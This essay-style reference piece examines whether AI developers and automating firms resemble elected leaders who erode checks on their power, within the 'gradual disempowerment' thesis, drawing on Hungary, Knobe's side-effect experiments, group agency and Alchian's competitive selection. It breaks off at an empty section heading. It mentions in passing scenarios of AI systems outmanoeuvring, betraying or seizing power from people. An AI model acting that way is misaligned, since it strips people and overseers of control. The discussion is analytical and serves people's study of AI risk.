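# Do AI developers and automating firms act as aggrandizers in gradual disempowerment?

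## Gradual disempowerment and executive aggrandizement

Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and states little by little, and eventually for good, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in the work that keeps those systems going. Executive aggrandizement is a political science term for elected leaders weakening the checks on their own power one by one, usually by legal means, and gaining from it.

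A dispute over who is responsible for gradual disempowerment has led to comparisons with executive aggrandizement. Accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to explain it by incentives and competition rather than anyone's intent, which is called an agentless framing. Critics object that companies and governments decide to automate, and that some of them gain power as a result, much like an elected leader who dismantles the courts. The companies in question are AI developers, which build the most capable AI models, and automating firms, which use AI or other machines to replace their workers or managers. Whether the comparison fits depends on details of both ideas that are easy to overlook.

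### Why societies might stop needing people

The standard statement of the thesis is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025), which asks why economies, cultures and states serve people even as well as they do. Part of its answer is that people control these systems explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that the systems have always needed people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Beliefs and customs need people to practice them and pass them on, and a custom that ruined those people tended to disappear with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this need has mattered more than explicit control, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

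Consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product in the United States, and payment for labour has taken about 60% for over a century. So the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Someone can buy it because farmers, hauliers and baristas work for their own reasons, and because she has money, mainly from doing useful work herself. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, there may be no other work to move on to, and money would no longer go mainly to workers. Coffee might still be made, but if the buyer can't earn money by working, it is less clear why anyone would make it for her.

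The loss could be relative, with people living comfortably, perhaps better than now, while their share of the decisions shrinks. It could also be absolute, with people unable to afford land, energy or food because machines use the resources more profitably. "Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that trouble in one system will spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy then lets them earn more. A remedy in one system can also weaken people's influence in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. The worst outcome the paper describes is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, possibly extinction.

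The argument rests on incentives, historical parallels and one stylised curve in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. The paper contains no measurements and lists ways of measuring human influence as future work. If its premises hold, the argument establishes a route by which people could lose power. Who, if anyone, would be leading them down that route is a separate question that requires a close look at the wording.

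### Three meanings of "agentless"

Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that even incremental progress in AI, "without any coordinated power-seeking", poses a substantial risk of human disempowerment. They do not say whose power-seeking, but the sentence before it concerns AIs that outmanoeuvre people or betray them in concert, so they probably mean power-seeking by AIs. They remove most of the doubt later by writing that the drift towards disempowerment need not come from "a deliberate scheme or power-grab by AI systems".

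The list directly below that line covers what is already driving gradual disempowerment, and every item on it involves people or human organisations acting deliberately. Companies that build AI have reason to resist some forms of regulation to protect future profits. States race each other in research and development. Some individuals, for their own reasons, are trying to reduce the stigma on romantic relationships with AI.

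The word "agentless" can express at least three different claims. One is that no AI plots the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues make a cautious version of this claim, that the process can happen without a plot, which doesn't rule one out.

Another claim is that no human being intends the total result. "Gradual Disempowerment" comes close to this when it concludes that the effect can arise from "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". A firm that dismisses its accountants wants lower costs and has no view on whether humanity should steer the economy. But the claim concerns only the total result, and any of the actions that contribute to it may still be intended to have harmful effects of their own. The paper cites the tobacco industry's decades of work on policy and public attitudes, and it mentions cultural movements whose harms were often predictable or intended. Similarly,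 a company that lobbies against a rule intends the rule to fail. The paper also doesn't rule out that someone wants the total result, only holding that it could come about without such a person.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is pessimistic about restraint by one firm or one country acting alone, but it doesn't accept the boldest version of the argument, that no human choice matters because anyone who holds back will lose out to someone who doesn't. One sentence in its summary leans towards this view, predicting that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually be displaced. However, the paper also says that "it is currently possible to intervene", and it suggests mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, progressive taxes on AI revenues and international coordination, all of which assume that choices matter.

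Readers can easily get from the modest claims to the bold one because much of the paper describes people as subject to pressures and incentives, and seldom as the ones who decide. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) later states the idea more strictly, defining gradual disempowerment as a permanent loss of human agency through institutional mechanisms that "require no malice". That may well be true, but people who gather power usually believe they will use it well, so an absence of malice is no evidence that they were not gathering it.

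Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that choice doesn't matter, so showing that companies choose to automate or lobby does not refute them. Establishing that a company resembles an aggrandizing leader requires showing something more specific than choice, and political scientists have spent some time working out what that is.

### How elected leaders take checks apart

Nancy Bermeo named executive aggrandizement. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) complained that her colleagues had studied the economic and institutional correlates of democratic collapse more than "choices and choosers". She found that the choosers' methods had changed. Executive coups, in which an elected president suspends the constitution in a single act, happened five times in the 1990s but only once between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Executive aggrandizement, which is slower, was becoming more common.

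Bermeo defines executive aggrandizement as occurring when "elected executives weaken checks on executive power one by one", through a series of institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge what the executive wants. In this report, a check is any arrangement by which others can refuse, correct, regulate or remove a powerful actor. The leader stays in office throughout and uses legal channels. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change is either put to some kind of vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people. In Turkey, for instance, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave his justice minister power over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges, and within six months more than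 three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

Bermeo's account complicates any simple contrast with gradual disempowerment in two ways. First, she too explains behaviour by incentives. Hostile media, street protest, legislators and judges had forced all three of Rafael Correa's elected predecessors as president of Ecuador out of office early. Bermeo found it predictable that Correa went after the media, civic groups and the legislature, and she calls such moves "rational responses to local and international incentives". Behaviour can therefore be explained by incentives and still be someone's deliberate act. Second, she warns that a bad purpose is hard to prove, because ordinary democracies revise their election and media laws all the time, and some of the institutions that aggrandizers attack are themselves corrupt or undemocratic.

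### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Bermeo discusses Turkey and Ecuador in detail and mentions Hungary's Viktor Orbán only in passing. Hungary is now the better example because we can follow the case from the first amendment to Orbán's defeat.

In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic allies won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution on their own. They amended it ten times and then quickly adopted a new one, according to *Constitution for a new Hungary* (2011), by the Warsaw research centre OSW. They also wrote much of their programme into "cardinal laws", which only another two-thirds majority can change. Such rules normally force parties to find a consensus. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, describes how Fidesz used them to constrain later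 majorities.

Fidesz targeted the courts early. In 2011 it lowered the mandatory retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out senior judges. The EU's Court of Justice found the change unlawful in 2012. In 2013 the government lifted the retirement age so that five Constitutional Court judges it favoured could stay on, as Human Rights Watch noted in *Hungary* (2026). Over the years the two-thirds majority also filled key posts in the supreme court, the prosecution service and the State Audit Office.

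Fidesz influenced the media more through appointments and money than through bans. The prime minister recommended the head of the media authority, who served a long term and also chaired the council that regulates broadcasters. The government was the country's largest advertiser and favoured friendly outlets. By the 2026 campaign, according to the monitoring that Hispán cites, the main public channel gave the government about 43% of its news airtime and Fidesz another 22%, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. The leading opposition party, TISZA, got about 29%, most of it negative.

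Fidesz changed the electoral rules repeatedly. Of the 199 parliamentary seats, 106 go to the winners of single districts and 93 to party lists, with a compensation mechanism that favours the largest party. In 2020 Fidesz raised the number of districts a party must contest before it can field a national list. In 2024 it redrew district boundaries without an independent commission, and Budapest lost seats. In 2025 it abolished the limits on campaign spending.

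Orbán then lost the election of 12 April 2026. With turnout near 80%, TISZA, led by Péter Magyar, won 53.2% of the list vote and 141 seats, or 71% of parliament. Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats. The electoral system had repeatedly inflated Fidesz's majorities, and this time it inflated TISZA's. Orbán conceded the same night. Election monitors from ODIHR, an office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, concluded in their *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that voters had a genuine choice but that there was "no level playing field".

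### The four-part test

Bermeo's definition includes or presupposes four conditions that apply to actors other than presidents. Using them as a test is this reference's idea, not Bermeo's.

- Discretion: could the actor have done otherwise without being driven out of business or out of power? Bermeo's interest in choosers presupposes that it could.
- Aim: was the actor after more control? Her definition only hints at this, and her warning about hidden purposes marks it as the hardest condition to show.
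- Gain: did the actor end up with more control?
- Weakened check: did the actor's own conduct make it harder for others to refuse, correct, regulate or remove it?

An actor that meets all four is an aggrandizer. The test doesn't require elected office, since companies have none, so it also drops the democratic mandate that lets a president claim to speak for the voters. Unlike the loose comparison, it excludes a firm that automates because it would otherwise go bankrupt, since that firm lacks discretion. A firm that automates freely and gains power by it, but leaves its regulators and its workers' right to strike alone, has weakened no check in the relevant sense, unless replacing the workers itself makes strikes ineffective. That last case is difficult, and the Hungarian example doesn't settle it.

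Orbán's government clearly had discretion. It had the votes to govern comfortably under the old rules, and no rival was ready to lower the judges' retirement age if Fidesz held back. The risk of losing a fair election can't count as being driven out of power, or no incumbent would ever have discretion. So Orbán couldn't deny having discretion by saying that he was protecting himself after losing office in 2002.

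The aim is more open to argument. The Hungarian Government argued in *Hungary's Constitution and Cardinal Laws* that there is no single standard model of democracy, and a defender quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) thought it natural for a majority to use the authority it had won at the polls. These arguments support the majority's right to change the rules, but they don't explain the pattern of the changes. The government lowered a retirement age when that removed judges it had inherited, and lifted one when that kept judges it preferred. A wish for control can explain both moves, but a theory about the proper age for judges cannot. Orbán also said in 2014 that he was building an "illiberal" democracy (Bakó 2023), but this is weaker evidence than the retirement ages because a leader can want such a system for reasons other than his own power.

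Fidesz gained control over appointments directly. It is harder to say how much of its sixteen years in office it owed to the changed rules, since it also won a great many votes. Halmai (2018), in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary*, judged that the safeguards of the rule of law had weakened significantly, though neither a single-party state nor a police state had returned. Fidesz's defeat in 2026 fits that judgement, because elections still worked as a check, though on worse terms for the opposition than before. Orbán's government meets all four conditions. The eventual failure of its project does not change this, because the test is whether an actor weakened a check.

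The new government is a harder case. In June 2026 parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning (OSW, *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). In July TISZA used its two-thirds majority to pass a larger amendment that set age limits for constitutional judges, limited time in parliament and created a way to remove the president (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz parliament had elected, said he had no choice but to approve it, and stepped down (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026). Human Rights Watch had objected beforehand that the government was avoiding the existing impeachment procedure and had given the public five days to comment. It compared the age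 limit for judges to what Fidesz did in 2011.

Magyar's government clearly had discretion, and it gained a say over who fills offices that could have obstructed it. Whether it weakened checks or repaired captured ones depends on how independent those offices were before and on what the government intended. The eight-year limit also binds Magyar, which counts against reading the whole programme as a power grab. But the new retirement age for constitutional judges is 70, and the court's president, whom Magyar wanted out of office, was 70.

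## The objection that companies and states choose this outcome

Critics of the agentless framing argue about AI, roughly as Bermeo did about democratic collapse, that scholars have studied the conditions and neglected the people who choose. Companies decide what AI to build and whom to replace with it. Governments decide what to buy, what to permit and which of their own officials they can do without. The critics draw different conclusions from this, and only some claim that anybody wants other people to lose influence.

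### Technology as an open door

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the thesis itself. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls two accounts of gradual AI risk technologically deterministic. One is by Kulveit and colleagues. The other is by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulating until society collapses. Strong technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker version holds that society also influences technology, but that technology has the greater influence.

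Jedlička finds the clearest sign of determinism in how the two accounts use feedback. Both describe loops in which one harm feeds another, but he finds none that would slow the process down. He would expect some, because people who lose out to machines have often organised against them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička blames the omission on a style of social theory that treats society as interacting systems and largely leaves out conflict and agency. People then appear as "relatively static onlookers".

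Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People act both when they invent the technology and when they adopt it. Jedlička adds that in modern times those who want to walk through a door may hire others to open it, as the American military did when it paid for the network that became the internet. The image fits AI well, since AI developers open the door and automating firms and governments walk through it. These customers pay for the next model, so neither group can easily hold the other solely responsible for the decision.

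The charge of determinism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, whose proposed remedies assume that people can still change course. Jedlička acknowledges that both accounts mention ways of governing AI. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for forces that hold the process back, such as strikes, but argue that these weaken as people become less necessary, and a strike can't stop work that no longer depends on the strikers. The Luddites are an awkward precedent here, because Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

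Jedlička's complaint about conflict is more persuasive. Kulveit and colleagues give little space to organised revolt and assume that security forces equipped with AI could contain it. They may be right, but a trend in AI capabilities can't establish who would win such a fight. Jedlička doesn't claim that a revolt would succeed. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may entrench the order that provoked it.

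These points bear much more on whether the outcome is fixed than on whether anyone is seeking it. Jedlička describes a "tech-industrial complex" of large companies, investors and government agencies with influence over legislators, but he mainly wants to bring the people who resist back into the account. He doesn't argue that the companies set out to disempower them.

### Who does the choosing

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), does make a claim about motive. In *AI's biggest secret* (2025), an essay for the magazine Prospect, he writes that the word missing from much of the discussion of AI is "choice", and he lists four choices:

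- Developers can try to build machines that match people at almost everything, or tools that make people more capable.
- Businesses can automate the tasks that workers already do, or create new ones for them.
- Developers can build large all-purpose models, or specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.
- Countries can treat AI as a contest, or share information and agree on rules.

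To show that the alternatives are real, Acemoglu cites J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist who in 1960 imagined people and computers thinking in close partnership. Acemoglu credits work in that tradition with the computer mouse, hyperlinks and the internet. His doubts about how useful all-purpose models would be to business have dated quickly, but they don't affect his point that people chose among different ways to build computers.

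He believes that a small group of companies and executives are now choosing in their own interest, to make money and increase their power over everyone else. His economic explanation is that technology companies know how to earn money from automation and advertising, and that hostile relations between American managers and workers make it attractive to depend less on workers. He suspects that an ideological reason matters more, the belief that machines should surpass people. He often sees behind this belief a wish that machines controlled by a few people should rule over the rest.

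If Acemoglu is right about the wish to depend less on workers, the critics are right that there are aggrandizers. But he calls this agenda veiled and quotes no executive or company document as evidence for it. His economic explanation is easier to check, and part of it fits the agentless framing, since a company that sells automation because it knows how to sell it is following an incentive. However, workers who can walk out are a check on their managers, so a manager who automates to be free of them is seeking control, even if profit is the further goal.

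The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, objects in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* to calling AI's future "inevitable". It argues that such talk helps the industry escape scrutiny, and that technology companies have used AI, both as a product and as a marketing term, to "cement and grow" their power. It bases this partly on the industry's belief that bigger models are better. Around 2012 it became clear that more data and computing power improved results, and the companies that already had both moved quickly to hire the experts and extend their lead. The institute doesn't think it is a coincidence that this approach benefits the companies that own the computers.

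Yet a company that only wanted better models might have done the same. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, describes experimentally found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing power that go into it. The returns diminish, but they are predictable enough that a company hoping to win the commercial race had to buy both on a massive scale. This concentrated control over AI in few hands, whether or not anyone wanted that. So if an approach suits powerful companies, that is only weak evidence that they adopted it for the sake of power.

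Kasy, an economist at Oxford, locates the choice more precisely, in the objective an AI system is given. He defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise some measurable objective. In practice, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy picks that objective. In his view, people usually fight over an AI system because they dispute its objective, and rarely because the system failed to achieve it.

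Two of Kasy's examples show why this matters for the question of intent. Some employers use AI to screen out job applicants who seem likely to join a union, with the aim of weakening a check. Social media companies use AI to keep people engaged, which often means promoting emotional political content, and public debate suffers. Autor, an MIT economist who reviewed the book on which Kasy's brief draws, writes that to the company such damage is "someone else's problem" (Autor 2026). These companies also chose their systems, but the damage to public debate is a by-product of that choice rather than its aim.

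Kasy also accuses platforms of deliberately creating near-monopolies. Social networks could let users contact people on other networks, as phone companies do, but they block this so that users who leave lose their contacts. The platform benefits only because this weakens users' power to refuse its terms. Kasy doesn't measure how common union screening is, and he generally assumes companies maximise profit, which is a more modest view of their motives than Acemoglu's.

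The critics' case addresses states most directly in the ethics statement at the end of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. In the study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The statement is separate from the experiment's findings and presents what it calls an alternative ethical perspective. On this view, the most urgent harms come from the "deliberate and strategically aligned deployment" of AI by powerful states and companies, for surveillance, control of information, automation of labour and military purposes. The same passage describes those institutions as operating under competitive, commercial or geopolitical incentives. The two descriptions are compatible, as Bermeo's account of Ecuador showed. But a ministry can deliberately deploy a surveillance system without aiming to erode democracy, and the statement warns only that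 such systems may have that effect.

### From choosing to aggrandizing

None of these critics sets the objection out as a formal argument. Assembled from their writings, it would run like this:

1. Companies and governments choose to build AI, to replace people with it and to let it make decisions.
2. They know that this reduces other people's influence.
3. They gain power from it.
4. So they are aggrandizers.

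The conclusion doesn't follow, even if every premise is true. Suppose a baker opens a shop in a village that already has a bakery. Her bread is better, and she knows that the other shop will probably close, which will let her raise her prices. She chose to open the shop, foresaw the result and gained from it. She also weakened a check on her, since customers can no longer refuse her prices by going elsewhere. But if she only wanted to sell good bread, it would be strange to class her with Orbán as an aggrandizer.

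Now suppose she sold bread below cost until her rival closed, and then raised her prices. The village ends up in the same position, but this time she gave up money to get rid of the competition, which makes sense only if she wanted it gone. The second baker had an aim that the first lacked, so the argument needs the further premise that the companies and governments wanted more control, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

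A defender of the argument might drop the requirement and count as an aggrandizer anyone who knowingly gains power at other people's expense. That would make the conclusion easy to reach but uninteresting. Almost every successful competitor would qualify, so the comparison with leaders who dismantle courts would not distinguish AI companies from any other successful business.

### What large companies acknowledge

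The claim that companies know the effects also needs evidence, and it bears on whether they aim at those effects, since nobody can aim at a result they have never thought of. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined which AI risks companies acknowledge in public. They took the 100 largest listed companies in the world by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to mark the passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People checked every classification. The researchers also invited the companies to correct the record, and 16 replied.

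About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues estimate that the share is 62% among the largest 1,000. Companies rarely acknowledged the risks closest to gradual disempowerment.

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 companies (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination (the risk companies acknowledged most) | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
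| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 3.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0.0% |

"Loss of human agency" covers people handing key decisions to AI, and AI systems whose decisions diminish human control. "Power centralization" means that AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it. The 272 experts in a companion survey placed it among the five risks most likely to cause severe harm by 2030. "Competitive dynamics" means racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, so hardly any of these companies publicly names as a risk the pressure that the agentless framing treats as the cause of disempowerment.

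Companies may recognise the risk of their own dominance without disclosing it. Saeri and colleagues stress that disclosure is an imperfect guide to what a company recognises internally, and note that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect those that fall on others. A company's dominance is a good example of a neglected risk, because it threatens competitors, workers and the public long before it threatens shareholders. A company seeking power would also have little reason to list its own success as a risk.

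The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares. The 100 largest companies do include 13 developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. The study therefore does little to strengthen or weaken premise 2. It rules out the idea that large companies openly accept responsibility for concentrating power, but it doesn't show whether companies that leave out a risk are unaware of it or choose not to mention it. Internal documents could show this, which is one reason lawsuits and leaks matter more here than annual reports.

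### Intended results and foreseen side effects

Even if companies know that they are contributing to gradual disempowerment, they may not intend it. Philosophers usually distinguish intended results from foreseen side effects, though many people would say that anyone who knowingly causes harm causes it on purpose. A person intends a result if it is their goal or a step towards their goal, while a side effect is something they expect but don't aim at. For example, a dentist who repairs a tooth expects the patient to feel pain but doesn't aim to cause it.

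Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested whether ordinary people make this distinction. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories each. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a programme will raise profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, with the predicted effects.

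Most people who read about the harm (82%) said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about the help (77%) said that he had not helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude was the same in both stories. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Of those who read about the harm, 77% called it intentional, and 70% of those who read about the help said it was not. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the effect intentional.

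The result has replicated well for the original story. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful replications. One of them, the 2018 project Many Labs 2, found a larger effect than Knobe did, which suggests that he had if anything understated it. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% of those who read the harmful version called the harm intentional.

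One attempt to replicate the effect clearly failed. A team in Iran, in a paper whose Persian title translates as *Assessing the Replicability of the Knobe Effect*, wrote sixteen scenarios, gave each to 26 university students, and found the asymmetry in none of them. Groups that small can easily miss a modest difference, but the difference in Knobe's own experiment was large. The effect may depend on the story or the country more than the chairman studies suggest.

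The critics might welcome these findings, because an executive who says he doesn't care about the workers and only wants the savings closely resembles Knobe's chairman, and most people would say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. However, Knobe didn't ask whether harming the environment was the chairman's aim, and the story rules that out, since his only goal is profit. Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman, hold that people can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. If they are right, Knobe's participants could all be correct and the chairman would still fail the aim condition of the four-part test.

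The asymmetry is also a reason to distrust our own reactions. If people call an effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, then a strong sense that AI companies are disempowering people on purpose may reflect how bad disempowerment would be rather than what the companies want. Knobe himself warned against treating ordinary usage as the final authority.

The chairman differs from an AI company in a way that helps the critics. He gets nothing from the damaged environment, so his indifference is believable. Suppose the vice-president had said that the programme would raise profits and also make it impossible for the staff to strike. If the chairman claimed not to care about that, he would be harder to believe, because a workforce that can't strike is worth a lot to him. When a foreseen effect benefits the person who causes it, the benefit is some evidence that they aimed at the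 effect, though the honest baker shows that it isn't proof.

Better evidence comes from what an actor does when gaining control and serving its official purpose require different actions, as they did when Orbán's government changed the judges' retirement ages. An automating firm that only wants lower costs should be satisfied if costs fall and its workers keep their bargaining power, whereas a firm that wants control will pay extra for it or try another method when the first one fails. Acemoglu argues that businesses sometimes automate when productivity barely improves, which could be a sign that they want control. But he also describes businesses rushing into AI because of the hype, and a firm that wastes money for that reason isn't trying to gain control.

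### Whether a company can intend anything

It may be a mistake to say that a company wants something, since a company consists of people with different wishes, and perhaps only they can have aims. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if its organisation lets it form goals and judgements and act on them consistently. They reach this conclusion through a puzzle about voting.

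Imagine a board of three directors who will replace their call centre with AI only if the system is reliable and also saves money.

| | Is it reliable? | Does it save money? | Replace the call centre? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views conflict because most directors accept each reason for replacing the call centre and most oppose replacing it. To have a coherent policy, the board has to depart from the majority view on at least one question. It could vote only on the two reasons and do whatever they imply. The company would then replace its call centre even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't in general be a simple tally of its members'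 attitudes. They also think a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options and controls which one it takes.

On this account, a company can aim at control even if most of its employees would be dismayed to hear it. The evidence would be in the plans it adopts and the orders it gives. A founder may also dream of ruling the world without the company having adopted that goal, although the founder's goals and the company's are closer when the founder controls the board. Acemoglu's ideological claim is mostly about people like this, so even if it is true, evidence is still needed to show how their beliefs became company policy.

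The account also limits which groups the critics can call aggrandizers. Fidesz could have aims because a party has leaders, votes and discipline. "The AI industry" and "the economy" have no procedure for forming a goal, so neither can be an aggrandizer unless its members organise, for instance through a lobbying group. The same caution applies to states, whose ministries, courts and legislatures often have different aims.

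In *A Conversation on Power and Republicanism*, Haugaard and Pettit agree that deliberate action lies behind many inequalities, but that a significant number are structural, meaning that they result from what people do without anyone intending them. They add that people come to see some structures, such as private property, as part of the natural order, which makes them seem less open to challenge. This supports the AI Now Institute's complaint about inevitability better than the Institute's suspicions about motive do, because people could still change an outcome that nobody intended.

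### Power with nobody to blame

If nobody intended a loss of influence, it is unclear whether anyone exercised power in bringing it about. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes debate this question in *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), which is written as a dialogue. They agree that structures do not determine everything and that power is not limited to conscious, intentional acts.

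Lukes thinks that power belongs to agents, because part of the point of identifying the powerful is to hold someone responsible. But he thinks agents can have power that they never use or whose effects they don't intend, and can exercise it by doing nothing. They need only have been able to make a difference by acting otherwise. His example is the shortage of decent, affordable housing for poor and racially oppressed people in older American cities. A landlord who discriminates has power over them, and so does an official who could have eased the shortage but never noticed that it was a problem. But where the shortage results from the uncoordinated decisions of renters, buyers, lenders and planners, Lukes calls it structural and doesn't attribute it to anyone's power.

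Hayward objects to drawing the line there. People also make those uncoordinated decisions, the effects are unequal, and people could often change them. If we speak of power only when someone is to blame, we overlook constraints that matter just as much to those who live under them. In an earlier article, *On power and responsibility* (2006), she proposed judging power relations by how far they allow the people they affect to help shape and reshape them. By that standard, gradual disempowerment would be objectionable even if every company involved were blameless, because the thesis predicts that people will lose this ability.

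The two do agree on a distinction between moral and political responsibility that critics of AI companies could use. Someone who is morally responsible for an outcome can be blamed for it. Political responsibility covers outcomes that many people contribute to, possibly without any of them being at fault, and concerns who should now put things right. A company can be politically responsible for what automation does to people's influence without having aimed at it, and on Lukes's view it may count as powerful for that reason. But an inept official can count as powerful too, and he is not an aggrandizer in the way that an elected leader who packs a court is. Critics therefore need less evidence to show that a company is responsible than to show that it is an aggrandizer, and most of the evidence they offer is evidence of responsibility.

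Some theorists see the choice between agents and structures as less stark than the dialogue makes it. Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, argues that both theorists work with a flawed idea of structure and that each framework leaves some cases unexplained. Keith Dowding, in *Agency and structure* (2008), holds that agent-based and structural accounts can describe the same events without contradiction, and that a writer's choice between them shows what the writer is committed to changing. That seems right about much of the disagreement between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics. One side wants to change the incentives and the other wants to hold companies to account, but their descriptions of a firm replacing its staff may both be true. Whether a given firm wanted control, however, is a question of fact that choosing one kind of account over the other can't settle.

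Lukes's condition also casts doubt on the critics' first premise. If a rival would have built the same system anyway, a developer's restraint would have made no difference, so by his test the developer had little power over the result, however deliberately it acted. But Lukes allows that actors can make a difference together as well as separately. A handful of developers that could not have changed the outcome alone would still have had power over it if they could have changed it by agreement.

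## How competition can erode human influence without intent

If the companies that rely least on people tend to grow fastest, people could lose influence even when every company only wants to stay in business. This would happen through competitive selection, in which actors with a more competitive practice grow while the others shrink or copy them, whatever anyone intends. Competitive selection is the best argument for the agentless framing, and Kulveit and colleagues rely on it when they predict that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't.

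### Survival without foresight

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, by the economist Armen Alchian (1950), gives the classic account. It argues that firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the profits come from calculation, habit or luck. Alchian started from this market process because he thought the usual assumption in economics, that firms maximise their profits, is no guide to action when nobody can foresee the results of a decision.

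Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, because drivers on the other roads will run out of petrol. The prediction holds even though none of the travellers chose the road for its petrol. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move there too, because the drivers stranded on that road can refuel, and no driver needs to change route.

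Another of his examples is closer to automation. Wages rise, and every businessman an economist asks says he doesn't adjust his workforce in response. But firms that happened to employ fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, even though no manager has replaced anybody.

Alchian first left purpose out of his model to see what the market could do without it, then added it back, because he did not believe that real managers act blindly. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because a mistake is harder to excuse when nobody else is making it. Some copy badly and happen on something better. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

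With AI, the process would go like this:

1. Firms differ in how much work they give to AI, for whatever reason.
2. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, the firms that use more of it can cut their prices or expand, so they grow faster.
3. Managers elsewhere notice and copy them.
4. Firms that still refuse lose customers and investors, until they close or a rival buys them.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to expect automating firms to have a large advantage. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people must also meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Expectations can add to the advantage. If people think AI will take over translation, fewer will train as translators and fewer firms will pay for training, so good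 human translators may become scarce before AI can replace them.

Alchian's account also gives a reason not to infer aims from results. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Anyone who met only those pairs might credit the leaders with great skill. Similarly, a company's rise to dominance is weak evidence that it was trying to gain control.

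### Why states adopt what their rivals adopt

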